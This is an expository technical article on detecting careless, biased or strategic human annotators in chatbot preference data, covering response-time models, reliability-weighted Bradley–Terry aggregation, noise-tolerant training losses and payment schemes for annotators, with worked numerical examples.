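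Patterns of clicks are easy to check and can be very convincing evidence of carelessness. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) analysed 52,043 comparisons of image quality by 342 people online. Its method for finding biased annotators mostly picked out people who had clicked on the same side almost every time, some of them always on the left. The researchers later found that the website had selected the left button by default, so lazy annotators could just confirm it.

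Easy comparisons can produce fast responses, but they don't produce long runs of same-side answers if the software shuffles the sides. An attentive annotator then has only about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the left answer 20 times in a row. However, checking for such runs doesn't catch random clicking. It also missed much of the carelessness in the questionnaires that Goldammer and colleagues studied, where some participants were trying not to get caught.

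### Are fast choices more random?

If fast choices are often careless, people should contradict themselves more when they choose quickly. The closest test is *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed 52 people who answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled.

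The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched that person's most common answer to it. Removing fast answers did not increase stability. The average was 93.1% for all answers, 93.0% for those that took at least three seconds, 92.8% for at least six and 92.1% for at least nine, and the differences were not statistically significant.

On the three most divisive pairs, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice, compared with 9 to 10 seconds when they stuck to it. Answers were also less stable for people who, as a Bradley–Terry model of their other choices suggested, valued the two patients about equally. The drift-diffusion model predicts both results for attentive people.

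The study by Boerstler and colleagues is less informative about careless answers, because its data probably contained few of them. They recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 98% and discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check. Participants may also have recognised pairs they had already seen many times and quickly repeated their earlier answers. That would make fast answers look stable even if people no longer thought about them.

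*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), which reports another choice experiment, also found that less consistent people took longer. The paper suggests that the slower people may have had less cognitive ability, been prone to second thoughts, or lacked clear preferences, in which case the extra time didn't help them.

A developer could run a similar test without removing anyone first. Suppose again that 20% of answers are two-second coin flips and that every pair has a utility difference of 1. An answer given in under five seconds would match a slower answer to the same pair 60% of the time, while two slower answers would match 79% of the time. If every annotator were attentive, both figures would be 79%. In a real dataset, the fast answers would include more of the easy pairs, so attentive annotators should agree with themselves more often when they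 answer quickly. If annotators instead agree with themselves less often when they answer quickly, many of the fast answers are probably careless.

### What coin flips do to estimates that use time

When some answers are careless, an estimate based on response times can be either better or worse than one based on choices alone. The following figures come from the drift-diffusion formulas, not from an experiment, and assume that the true utility difference is 1 and that 20% of answers are coin flips.

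Attentive annotators have a mean choice of 0.762 and a mean decision time of 0.762. The coin flips cancel out, so the overall mean choice is 0.8 × 0.762 = 0.609. An analyst who ignores the times and assumes that everyone was attentive gets a difference of 0.71. If the coin flips take 0.1 units of time, the average time is

0.8 × 0.762 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.629

and dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives 0.609 / 0.629 = 0.97, which is almost correct. The fast coin flips add nothing to the total of the choices and hardly anything to the total time, so the ratio nearly ignores them.

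The result is very different if the careless people are slow. The units in the table are converted to seconds using the earlier assumption that an attentive annotator needs 20 seconds to decide between two equally good answers.

| Time per coin flip | Choices alone | Choices divided by time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units (2 seconds) | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.76 units (15 seconds, same as attentive) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
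| 1.26 units (25 seconds) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 units (1 minute) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When someone looks at her phone for a minute and then clicks at random, her answer adds a minute to the total response time but on average favors neither option. The estimate then falls to half the true difference. Using response times helps if random answers take less than about 25 seconds and hurts if they take longer.

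Using response times can help more, but also hurt more, when preferences are strong. At a true difference of 3, choices alone give an estimate of 1.09. The ratio gives 2.79 if the random answers take two seconds and 0.92 if they take a minute. Fast careless answers are therefore a manageable problem for this estimator, but a few long interruptions can make it less accurate than choices alone.

Coin flips have a different effect on the weighting method of Echenique and colleagues, which gives fast answers more weight. With a known boundary of 1, its estimate averages 0.8 however long the coin flips take, because they cancel out. But each two-second coin flip counts nine times, so 20 of them in a sample of 100 answers would typically move the estimate up or down by about 0.4.

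Ranking by speed is the method most vulnerable to fast, careless answers. ResponseRank treats faster answers as stronger preferences, so it ranks an annotator's random two-second answers above her real strong preferences, even though about half of the random ones favour the worse option. Slow random answers do less damage because they rank at the bottom.

### Tired annotators may speed up or slow down

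Fatigue can make responses slower or faster. In the drift-diffusion model, a tired annotator may judge the answers less well, which lowers the drift, or become less cautious, which lowers the boundary. At a utility difference of 1, halving either one reduces her chance of choosing the better option from 88% to 73%. But her average decision time rises from 0.76 to 0.92 if the drift halves and falls to 0.23 if the boundary halves.

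In principle, response times could show what kind of fatigue an annotator has, which choices alone can't show. A developer would have to compare the annotator's response times late in the work with her earlier ones, on pairs of similar difficulty and length, and allow for her getting faster with practice.

In the PISA data, attentive students sped up even within a single screen. They took about twice as long as careless students on the second of seven questions about the environment. By the seventh, they were no slower than careless students, so response time no longer distinguished the two groups.

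Kupffer found some evidence that the speeding-up is partly carelessness. In an online study of 1,169 people, her measures flagged more participants for very fast answers in the last questionnaire than in the first, and more participants repeatedly ranked the statements in the same order. But fewer copied the order on the screen, perhaps because people had done that when they were new to the format and unsure. A developer who measured only copying would have concluded that people became more careful.

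*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) proposes CODERS, a method that searches each person's answers for the point where carelessness begins. This suits fatigue better than labeling the whole session careful or careless. CODERS found most of the partly careless respondents and wrongly flagged few careful ones, but these results come only from simulations.

### Lying takes no particular amount of time

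Response times are even less useful for detecting strategic answers. Schroeders and colleagues think that faking is probably much harder to detect than carelessness, since it depends on how well people can fake. They cite an experiment in which response times and browser tab switches detected cheating on an online knowledge test better than questions about honesty did. But those cheaters were looking up answers, which takes time and leaves traces, while an annotator who misreports her preference has nothing to look up.

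No experiment seems to have timed people giving strategic answers to pairwise comparisons. In theory, such answers could be fast or slow. A voter who recognises a favourite company's chatbot by its style can vote for it without reading further. A voter who first works out which answer is better, and then which vote would serve her purpose, will probably take longer than an honest voter.

The effect of a strategic answer still depends on its speed if the developer uses response times. Suppose 20% of annotators always choose the worse answer, and the rest are attentive with a true difference of 1. Choices alone give 0.43. With the weighting method of Echenique and colleagues, strategic votes that take 20 seconds count for little, and the estimate is 0.77. If the same people vote in two seconds, each of their votes counts nine times and the estimate is

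0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

which puts the worse answer ahead by as much as the better one really leads.

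## Does removing or down-weighting unreliable answers help?

Removing or down-weighting unreliable answers helps a lot when many annotators click at random, but hardly at all when a developer has already screened the annotators. Most methods judge annotators by how well their answers agree with everyone else's, so they can make results worse when most annotators share a bad habit. They can also treat people with unusual but sincere views as careless.

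### One pair and three annotators

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to online workers of varying quality. Their model gives each annotator a reliability, η, which is the probability that she reports the better option. If σ(d) is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability at a utility difference of d, then

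P(annotator chooses A over B) = η × σ(d) + (1 − η) × σ(−d)

An annotator with an η of 0.9 chooses the better option 68% of the time when the utility difference is 1. The rate falls to 50% with an η of 0.5 and to 36% with an η of 0.2. When one option is far better than the other, the rate approaches η.

Suppose one of two options is far better, but we don't know which. The annotator with an η of 0.9 votes for A, and the other two vote for B. A majority vote picks B, but the model weighs each vote by how much more likely it is if A is better:

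- The first annotator votes for A with a probability of 0.9 if A is better and 0.1 if B is, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9.
- The second is equally likely to vote for B in either case, so her vote changes nothing.
- The third votes for B with a probability of 0.8 if A is better and 0.2 if B is, so her vote for B multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4.

If the odds were even at first, they are now 36 to 1, a 97% chance that A is better. The annotator who is usually wrong is much more useful than the one who guesses.

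A voter with an η of 0.2 may have misread the instructions and been picking the worse answer all along. Inverting her votes works if she does this on every pair. Inverting doesn't work for a voter who promotes one company's chatbot, because she may answer honestly whenever that chatbot isn't involved and so have a high η overall.

### Where the reliability estimates come from

In practice nobody knows η in advance, and the model has to estimate it from how often annotators agree. If two annotators make independent errors on clear pairs, their agreement rate follows

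2 × agreement − 1 = (2η₁ − 1) × (2η₂ − 1)

Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which can't determine both of their reliabilities, but three annotators give three rates. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The votes fit reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but they fit 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 equally well, in which case all three annotators are usually wrong and the ranking is reversed.

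Using agreement in this way requires annotators who have judged some of the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) shows, for ordinary labelling tasks, that an annotator can skip many items as long as she shares some with several other annotators. It also helps if one well-trained annotator has labelled items in common with everyone else. Preference datasets for chatbots often have one annotation per pair and a different question each time, so the annotators have no shared items to compare. A developer could instead check each annotator against a reward model, but that model was trained on the same annotators' answers.

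Chen and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that most people are right. Their software starts with an η of 1 for everyone and estimates the utilities. It then re-estimates each person's η from how well her votes fit those utilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. They tested this on 4,000 simulated comparisons by 100 annotators. The table shows how many pairs of objects each method put in the right order.

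| Average η | Bradley–Terry | Reliability model | Reliability model with five test pairs per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

The model did well at an average η of 0.5 because η varied between annotators, so it could use the answers of those who were usually right and invert the answers of those who were usually wrong. At an average of 0.33, most annotators were usually wrong, and the model produced a ranking that was almost exactly backwards. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers was enough to correct the ranking's direction.

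### When the majority is wrong, or a minority disagrees

A majority that is right half the time can mislead a reliability model. Suppose six out of ten annotators always pick the longer answer, which is better in half of the pairs. The other four read carefully and report the better answer 90% of the time. The six always vote together, so the longer answer always wins and the model gives them an η of 1. The careful annotators agree with this result on 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and on 10% of the rest, or 50% overall. The model therefore treats their answers as random and gives them no weight.

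The plain Bradley–Terry model would do better here because it keeps the votes that carry information about quality, which the reliability model removes. With those votes included, the longer answer would get 96% of the votes when it is better and 64% when it is worse, so the scores would still reflect some of the difference in quality.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) offers a partial solution. Its model lets each worker's choice depend partly on irrelevant features of the task, such as which side of the screen an option appears on. But the analyst has to list those features in advance, which is hard when a feature, such as the length of a chatbot's answer, is only sometimes irrelevant.

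The model can also treat honest disagreement as unreliability. Suppose all ten annotators read carefully, but seven prefer brief answers and three prefer thorough ones, and each picks the kind she prefers 90% of the time. The brief answer gets 66% of the votes. The three agree with the majority only 10% of the time, so the model gives them an η of 0.1 and counts their votes for thorough answers as votes for brief ones, which raises the brief answer's support to 90%. If the three disagreed with the others on only half of the pairs, they would get an η of 0.5 and their votes would have no weight.

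### How much reliability models gain on real comparisons

On real data where the right answers are known, the gains from removing or down-weighting unreliable answers have been small. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared several models on about 250,000 judgments of which of two people looked older. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best reliability model 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap, so few bad workers remained. On a smaller set of judgments about which of two texts was harder to read, the plain model reached 68.0% and the model of Chen and colleagues 70.0%.

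Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed the right answer. Even when spammers made up 44% of workers, the reliability models lost little accuracy, while the plain model's accuracy fell substantially.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same pattern with real people, who compared pictures from 28 image-compression systems. When the researchers resampled the unscreened raters, the official winner came first 24% of the time under the plain model and 61% under their reliability model. With raters who had passed checks of their eyesight and screens, the figures were 98.9% and 99.9%. Screening the raters therefore helped far more than modelling their reliability. Even with the unscreened raters, the reliability model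 hardly changed the rest of the ranking.

On two datasets of chatbot comparisons, their model made almost no difference. Both models found the top chatbot every time in one, and in the other the success rate rose from 97.4% to 98.5%. (Two of the three authors worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, and the company paid for the image study.)

Reliability models also need many answers from each person. At a utility difference of 1, an attentive annotator picks the better option 73% of the time, compared with 50% for someone answering at random. After 20 comparisons, the standard error of each person's observed rate is about 10 or 11 percentage points, so the two groups overlap. Aczel and colleagues found that their model was no better than the plain one when each rater had made only a few comparisons.

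### Finding inattentive users without test questions

A company can test its paid annotators with pairs where it already knows which answer is better. It can't easily do this with chatbot users, who write their own questions and sometimes see two answers to choose from. The company doesn't know which of those answers is better, and it can't ask a user to repeat the question.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose changing how the chatbot generates the two answers. Usually both come from the same model. Cai and Li instead take one from a stronger model, A, and one from a weaker model, B. Attentive users should prefer A's answers more often, while someone clicking at random will choose each model half the time:

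chance of choosing A = 50% + attentiveness × (A's win rate − 50%)

A's win rate is how often people in general prefer its answers. Attentiveness runs from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone who always answers with care. If A's win rate is 74%, a user who chooses A 74% of the time has an attentiveness of 1, and one who chooses it 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The method doesn't use the text of the questions or the answers.

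With 50 clicks per user, chance alone moves the share of votes for A by about 7 percentage points, which at this win rate changes the estimated attentiveness by about 0.3. Cai and Li therefore also estimate the distribution of attentiveness across all users. Their algorithm starts with a guess at this distribution, uses it to estimate each user's attentiveness, improves the guess using those estimates, and repeats.

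The clicks alone can't determine A's win rate. If A's win rate is 60% and everyone is attentive, people choose A 60% of the time. They would do the same if A always gave the better answer and everyone had an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to determine the win rate.

The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin flips. They then used DPO to train a chatbot on data from all users or only from the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat its untrained version.

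| A's win rate over B | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering improved results by four to six points when the two models differed, but didn't help when they were the same. A large gap between the models makes inattentive users easier to identify, but Cai and Li cite evidence that very weak rejected answers can be poor training data. How many users to remove depends on how many are careless. When most were attentive, removing 20% worked best, and stricter filters discarded too much good data.

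These simulated users all had the same taste, so none could be removed for honest disagreement. Real users could be removed without being careless. Someone who asks simple questions that both models answer well may choose A only 55% of the time, however carefully she reads. If A's win rate is 74%, the method would estimate her attentiveness at 0.2. Someone who likes the weaker model's style would look careless too. But if the stronger model writes longer answers, a person who always clicks on the longer one would look perfectly attentive. Cai and Li acknowledge the problem with simple questions and suggest grouping users or questions by topic.

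### Training losses that expect wrong labels

A developer who can't tell which annotators are careless can still train the reward model to expect some wrong labels. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. If s is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, ordinary training minimises −log σ(s). A noise-tolerant version minimises

−log [0.9 × σ(s) + 0.1 × σ(−s)]

This is Chen and colleagues' formula with η set to 0.9 for every annotator. It mainly changes the effect of clicks that contradict the reward model. The table shows how strongly a single click pushes the two scores towards the annotator's choice.

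| Score gap in favour of the chosen answer | Ordinary loss | Noise-tolerant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The ordinary loss gives the most influence to clicks that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions, while the noise-tolerant loss gives them little, on the assumption that they are probably mistakes. This helps when the model is right, but if it has confidently learned something false, such as that longer answers are always better, it will be slow to learn from annotators who disagree.

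The formula also assumes that wrong labels are equally common on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that in preference data they typically aren't, because complex or ambiguous questions lead to more disagreement. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong on easy questions and 18% on hard ones, and the true utility difference is 1 in both cases. Ordinary training would estimate the difference as 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.61 on the hard ones. A loss that assumes 10% everywhere gives 1.25 and 0.78. The average is now about right, but the estimate for hard questions is still too low.

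Even when the assumptions hold, these losses may not help much. They handle random errors best, but flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model by less than one percentage point. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, and a single error rate doesn't correct them.

Other methods give each pair its own weight in the loss. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tried this on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair and is the dataset where response times had proved useless. Their method estimates how often each annotator says "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer, and uses these rates to infer the true answer for every pair. During training, a pair counts for more if reliable annotators agree on it.

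With DPO, this raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were larger with SimPO, another training method, which is more sensitive to bad labels. On a second dataset, SimPO alone had cut the Llama model's win rate on another test from 31.6% to 12.3%. The new method raised it to 25.6%, still lower than before any training, though higher than the original model's after adjusting for length.

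It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Removing the pairs annotators had said they were least confident about raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, about half of the full gain. Weighting the pairs without the inferred answers lowered the score to 42.5%.

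The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who made each annotation, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first annotations as one person's work, all the second as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between these six artificial annotators, and the method still helped on most tests. But if each artificial annotator is a mixture of people, the gains may come more from discarding contested pairs than from identifying reliable annotators. On MultiPref, most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had simply labelled very few pairs.

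### Filtering that changes one label in five

All these methods assume that a careful annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click on something.
- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out at that moment.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when someone misreads the scale.
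- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may still be weak.

They would exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce the next two kinds, and train on genuine preferences. The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

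One PRISM annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri's team examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The counts cover only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could reasonably have a preference about. Ratings can also change without changing which answer a person prefers, as when someone rates two answers 60 and 30 one day and 80 and 50 the next.

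In PluriHarms, filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reportedly changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. To get this figure, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per request, counted each rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared draws from all annotators with draws from the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

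Filtering may have changed fewer than the reported 18.6% of verdicts. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% could be the 17 alone out of about 91 requests, or all 28 out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Filtering would also shift the overall average rating by about 6.6 points, not the 13 the paper reports, because 13 is the difference between the two equal halves.

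### More accurate, or just stricter?

The PluriHarms result does not show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Judgments about which face is older can be checked against known ages, but there is no answer key for how harmful a request is. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Their measure of inconsistency is another reason for doubt. It divides the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random selections from all of her ratings, rather than comparing two ratings of the same request. Someone who gives every privacy request a 20 and every violent one a 90 therefore looks perfectly consistent. If another person rates five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads her ratings just as widely on other themes, her ratio is about 1, which the paper takes to suggest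 weak or absent preferences. But she may be the more careful reader if some of those privacy requests were innocent and others weren't.

This filter tends to remove more permissive annotators. The consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. A chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests. That might be an improvement if permissive annotators overlooked real dangers, but the filter might also just replace the group's standard with that of its stricter half. Demographic traits, politics and income explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer who checked only whether the filter removed too many people of one sex or age would find little wrong.

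Whether a developer should remove annotators depends on why it consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide on behalf of the public. A developer whose annotators are applying a written policy can reasonably remove people who don't follow it. But if the annotators are meant to represent the public, removing people because they disagree with the majority stops the group from doing so. The paper recommends separating the things that annotators judge and choosing the right role for each.

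Some filters allow for disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) argues that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels, and describes a method called CrowdTruth that penalises annotators less for disagreeing about ambiguous items. CrowdTruth protects annotators when opinion on an item is divided, but not a small minority that disagrees with a nearly unanimous majority.

Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators prefer brief answers, 20 prefer thorough ones and 10 flip coins. The first two groups pick the kind they prefer 90% of the time. The developer removes the 20 people who agree least with the majority. The coin-flippers agree with the majority about half the time, and those who prefer thorough answers do so only 10% of the time. With enough comparisons, the filter therefore removes everyone who prefers thorough answers and keeps every coin-flipper. The brief answer's share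 of the votes rises from 70% to 85%.

Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier answers avoids this mistake. If everyone answers some pairs twice, those who like thorough answers will repeat their choice 82% of the time, as often as the majority, while the coin-flippers will do so 50% of the time. Someone who always picks the longer answer would still pass this check. Repeat agreement also differs between groups, so removing people with low agreement may remove some groups more than others. Clayton and colleagues' correction for swapping errors at least keeps everyone's answers in the data.

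## Can payment schemes make careful and truthful answers worthwhile?

A bonus can make careful reading worthwhile if it raises an annotator's chance of getting the bonus enough to make up for the extra time. This is easiest when the company knows the right answer to some of the comparisons. On questions of taste, the company can pay annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, but then annotators who all use the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, can earn more than they would by answering honestly. There is little experimental evidence for any of these schemes.

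### The bonus at which reading pays

Suppose the annotator from the earlier example makes 100 comparisons for a flat $50. She can read for two and a half minutes per comparison or click after 30 seconds. If she values her time at $12 an hour, reading everything costs her an extra $40 in time and earns her no extra pay. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, notes that flat rates also leave slow, careful people with very low hourly wages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports figures comparable to those in the example from a real project, where each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents.

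The company could plant ten comparisons with known answers among the 100 and pay a bonus to anyone who gets at least nine of them right. Reading then pays if

bonus > cost of the extra effort / increase in the chance of getting the bonus

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) derives a rule for reviewers who compete for a bonus. Reading is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds the dollar value of the effort divided by the increase in the chance of winning. If a reviewer values the effort of reading at $40 and is right on 95% of planted questions when she reads and 50% when she doesn't, her chance of the bonus is 91% with reading and 1% without. The bonus therefore has to exceed $40/0.90, or about $44.

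This need not cost the company more than before, because the company can cut the flat payment to $10 and still pay a careful annotator about $50 on average. But she will miss the bonus 9% of the time through bad luck, and will then earn only $10 for more than four hours of careful work.

Paying for each correct planted answer would avoid this cliff but cost more. Reading raises her expected number of correct answers from 5 to 9.5, so each would have to be worth $40/4.5, or $8.89. A careful annotator would receive $84 on average, and someone clicking at random $44.

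The calculation changes if she can choose how many comparisons to read. Suppose 1,000 comparisons include 100 planted ones, and she gets a $450 bonus for answering at least 80 of those correctly. If she reads only 80% of the comparisons, she gets the bonus about 96% of the time. She saves $80 worth of time and loses about $17 in expected bonus, so she is better off skipping a fifth of the work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem for preference annotators who dislike financial risk. They calculate how much less the company gains than it would if it could observe effort directly. When people can choose any level of effort, quadrupling the number of checked answers cuts this shortfall to a quarter if pay rises steadily with the score, but only to slightly less than half if pay depends on whether the score reaches a single threshold. They cite an earlier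 result that favours the threshold when people can choose between only a few levels of effort, as in the first example.

### Planting questions that people can't spot

Planted questions encourage careful reading only if annotators can't recognise them. Otherwise people can read the planted ones and click through the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using a few dozen to a hundred, since a smaller set is easier to identify and exploit. It selects pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, so that the planted questions look like the other comparisons but have clear answers.

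The paper tested this with 90 people on Prolific, who each saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two pairs were planted, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The planted pairs looked like all the others for 45 people, and included an instruction such as "please select Response 2" for the other 45. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

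| Planted questions | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, but with so few people, the difference between the two kinds of question could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. All nine pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about close comparisons.

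Using a reward model to choose the questions also has a drawback. On most of the six datasets the researchers examined, the model agreed with the recorded labels on more than 90% of its most certain pairs. Some of the disagreements were probably annotators' mistakes, but others may have been the model's. If a careful annotator matches the planted answers 90% of the time instead of 95%, her chance of getting at least nine out of ten right falls from 91% to 74%.

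*Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (2023) proposes a stricter rule that discards all of a worker's comparisons if she gets any verified comparison wrong. With ten verified comparisons, this rule would have a 40% chance of discarding all the work of someone who is right 95% of the time.

### When there is no known answer

One public preference dataset includes the question "What is the history of the bed?" with two similar, reasonable summaries to compare. Any planted answer for this pair would be unfair, even if an expert chose it, because a careful annotator may disagree with the expert.

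Liu and colleagues calculate how many answers an expert would have to check to tell annotators who always read from those who sometimes click at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the expert would have to check at least 100 to 500. For an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is at least 10% to 50% of the week's work, so it might make as much sense for the company to pay the expert to do the labelling.

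One proposal is to repeat some pairs and pay people for consistency. This works well if careful people rarely contradict themselves. If a careful annotator repeats her choice 95% of the time, someone who reads only 80% of the pairs will do so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart with a 5% error rate each way. But people in Clayton and colleagues' political surveys repeated their choice only 77% of the time. If careful annotators were no more consistent than that, the careless one would repeat her choice 72% of the time, and telling them apart would take about 700 repeated pairs.

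Paying for consistency also rewards fixed habits, such as always picking the longer answer.

### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays an annotator when she agrees with a randomly chosen colleague, so she can earn less by answering honestly. If she prefers the shorter of two answers but knows that 70% of her colleagues prefer the longer one, she will match 30% of the time if she answers honestly and 70% of the time if she doesn't. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that someone may believe she is in the minority even after taking her own view as evidence of what others think.

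The reward for reading is also smallest on close pairs. The table assumes that her colleague reads carefully, that both follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same utilities, and that reading costs her 40 cents.

| Utility difference | Chance of a match if she reads | Payment per match at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.5% | $80 |
| 1 | 61% | $3.75 |
| 3 | 91% | $0.98 |

She doesn't know the utility difference before she starts, but she may notice after a few lines that a pair is close and stop reading. More sophisticated schemes can have a similar weakness. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) found, in simulations with questions about local businesses, that one such scheme tended to pay less for truthful answers to subjective questions than to factual ones.

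### Scoring an answer against two other comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for pairwise comparisons that doesn't require two people to judge the same pair. Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B. The rule uses a third answer, C, to the same question. One colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. If she picks A, she gets a bonus if the first colleague prefers C to B, and a penalty if the second prefers C to A:

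| Colleagues' choices | What they suggest | Her payment for picking A |
|---|---|---|
| C over B, A over C | A is better than B | 2 |
| C over B, C over A | C is the best | 0 |
| B over C, A over C | C is the worst | 0 |
| B over C, C over A | B is better than A | −2 |

The colleagues' answers give information about A and B only when C falls between them. The penalty applies when the three choices form a cycle.

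Honesty pays because her own preference is evidence about other people's. If she prefers A to B, then A is probably a good answer and B a poor one, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose the three answers have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, but nobody knows in advance which is which. Once she prefers A to B, there is a 58% chance that a colleague prefers C to B and a 42% chance that a colleague prefers C to A. Her expected payment is

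2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.33

If she reports the opposite of her preference, it is −0.33, and if she clicks at random, it is 0.

The general proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. If everyone reports the opposite of their preference, they earn the same as if they were all honest, because reversing every answer doesn't change which answers match.

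The proof also assumes that annotators have similar tastes, that nothing suggests in advance which answer will win, and that people care only about their payment. The paper gives the example of early and late adopters of new phones, who have opposite priorities. If one group's pay depends on the other group's answers, its members could earn more by lying. For chatbots, the rule needs at least three answers to every question, and adding the necessary comparisons can raise the total to as much as six times the original number.

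A single payment is also very noisy. To cover 40 cents of effort, each point has to be worth about $1.22. If the company adds two points to every payment so that nobody owes it money, each comparison costs about $2.85 instead of 50 cents. Adding up the points from 100 comparisons and paying one bonus is far cheaper. If the payments are independent, an attentive annotator scores about 33 and a random clicker about 0, each give or take 13. A bonus for scoring above 16 would go to about 90% of attentive annotators and 10% of random clickers, so a $50 bonus would be enough to make the effort worthwhile.

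### Tests on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated each person's payment, averaged over 100 random draws of items and colleagues. With the real rankings, 78.5% of people had a positive average payment, compared with about half when every answer was random. The figure was 76.3% among the paper's main group, 249 women of similar age and background. Only 69% of the sets of three items in that group satisfied strong transitivity, so the rule can work despite some violations.

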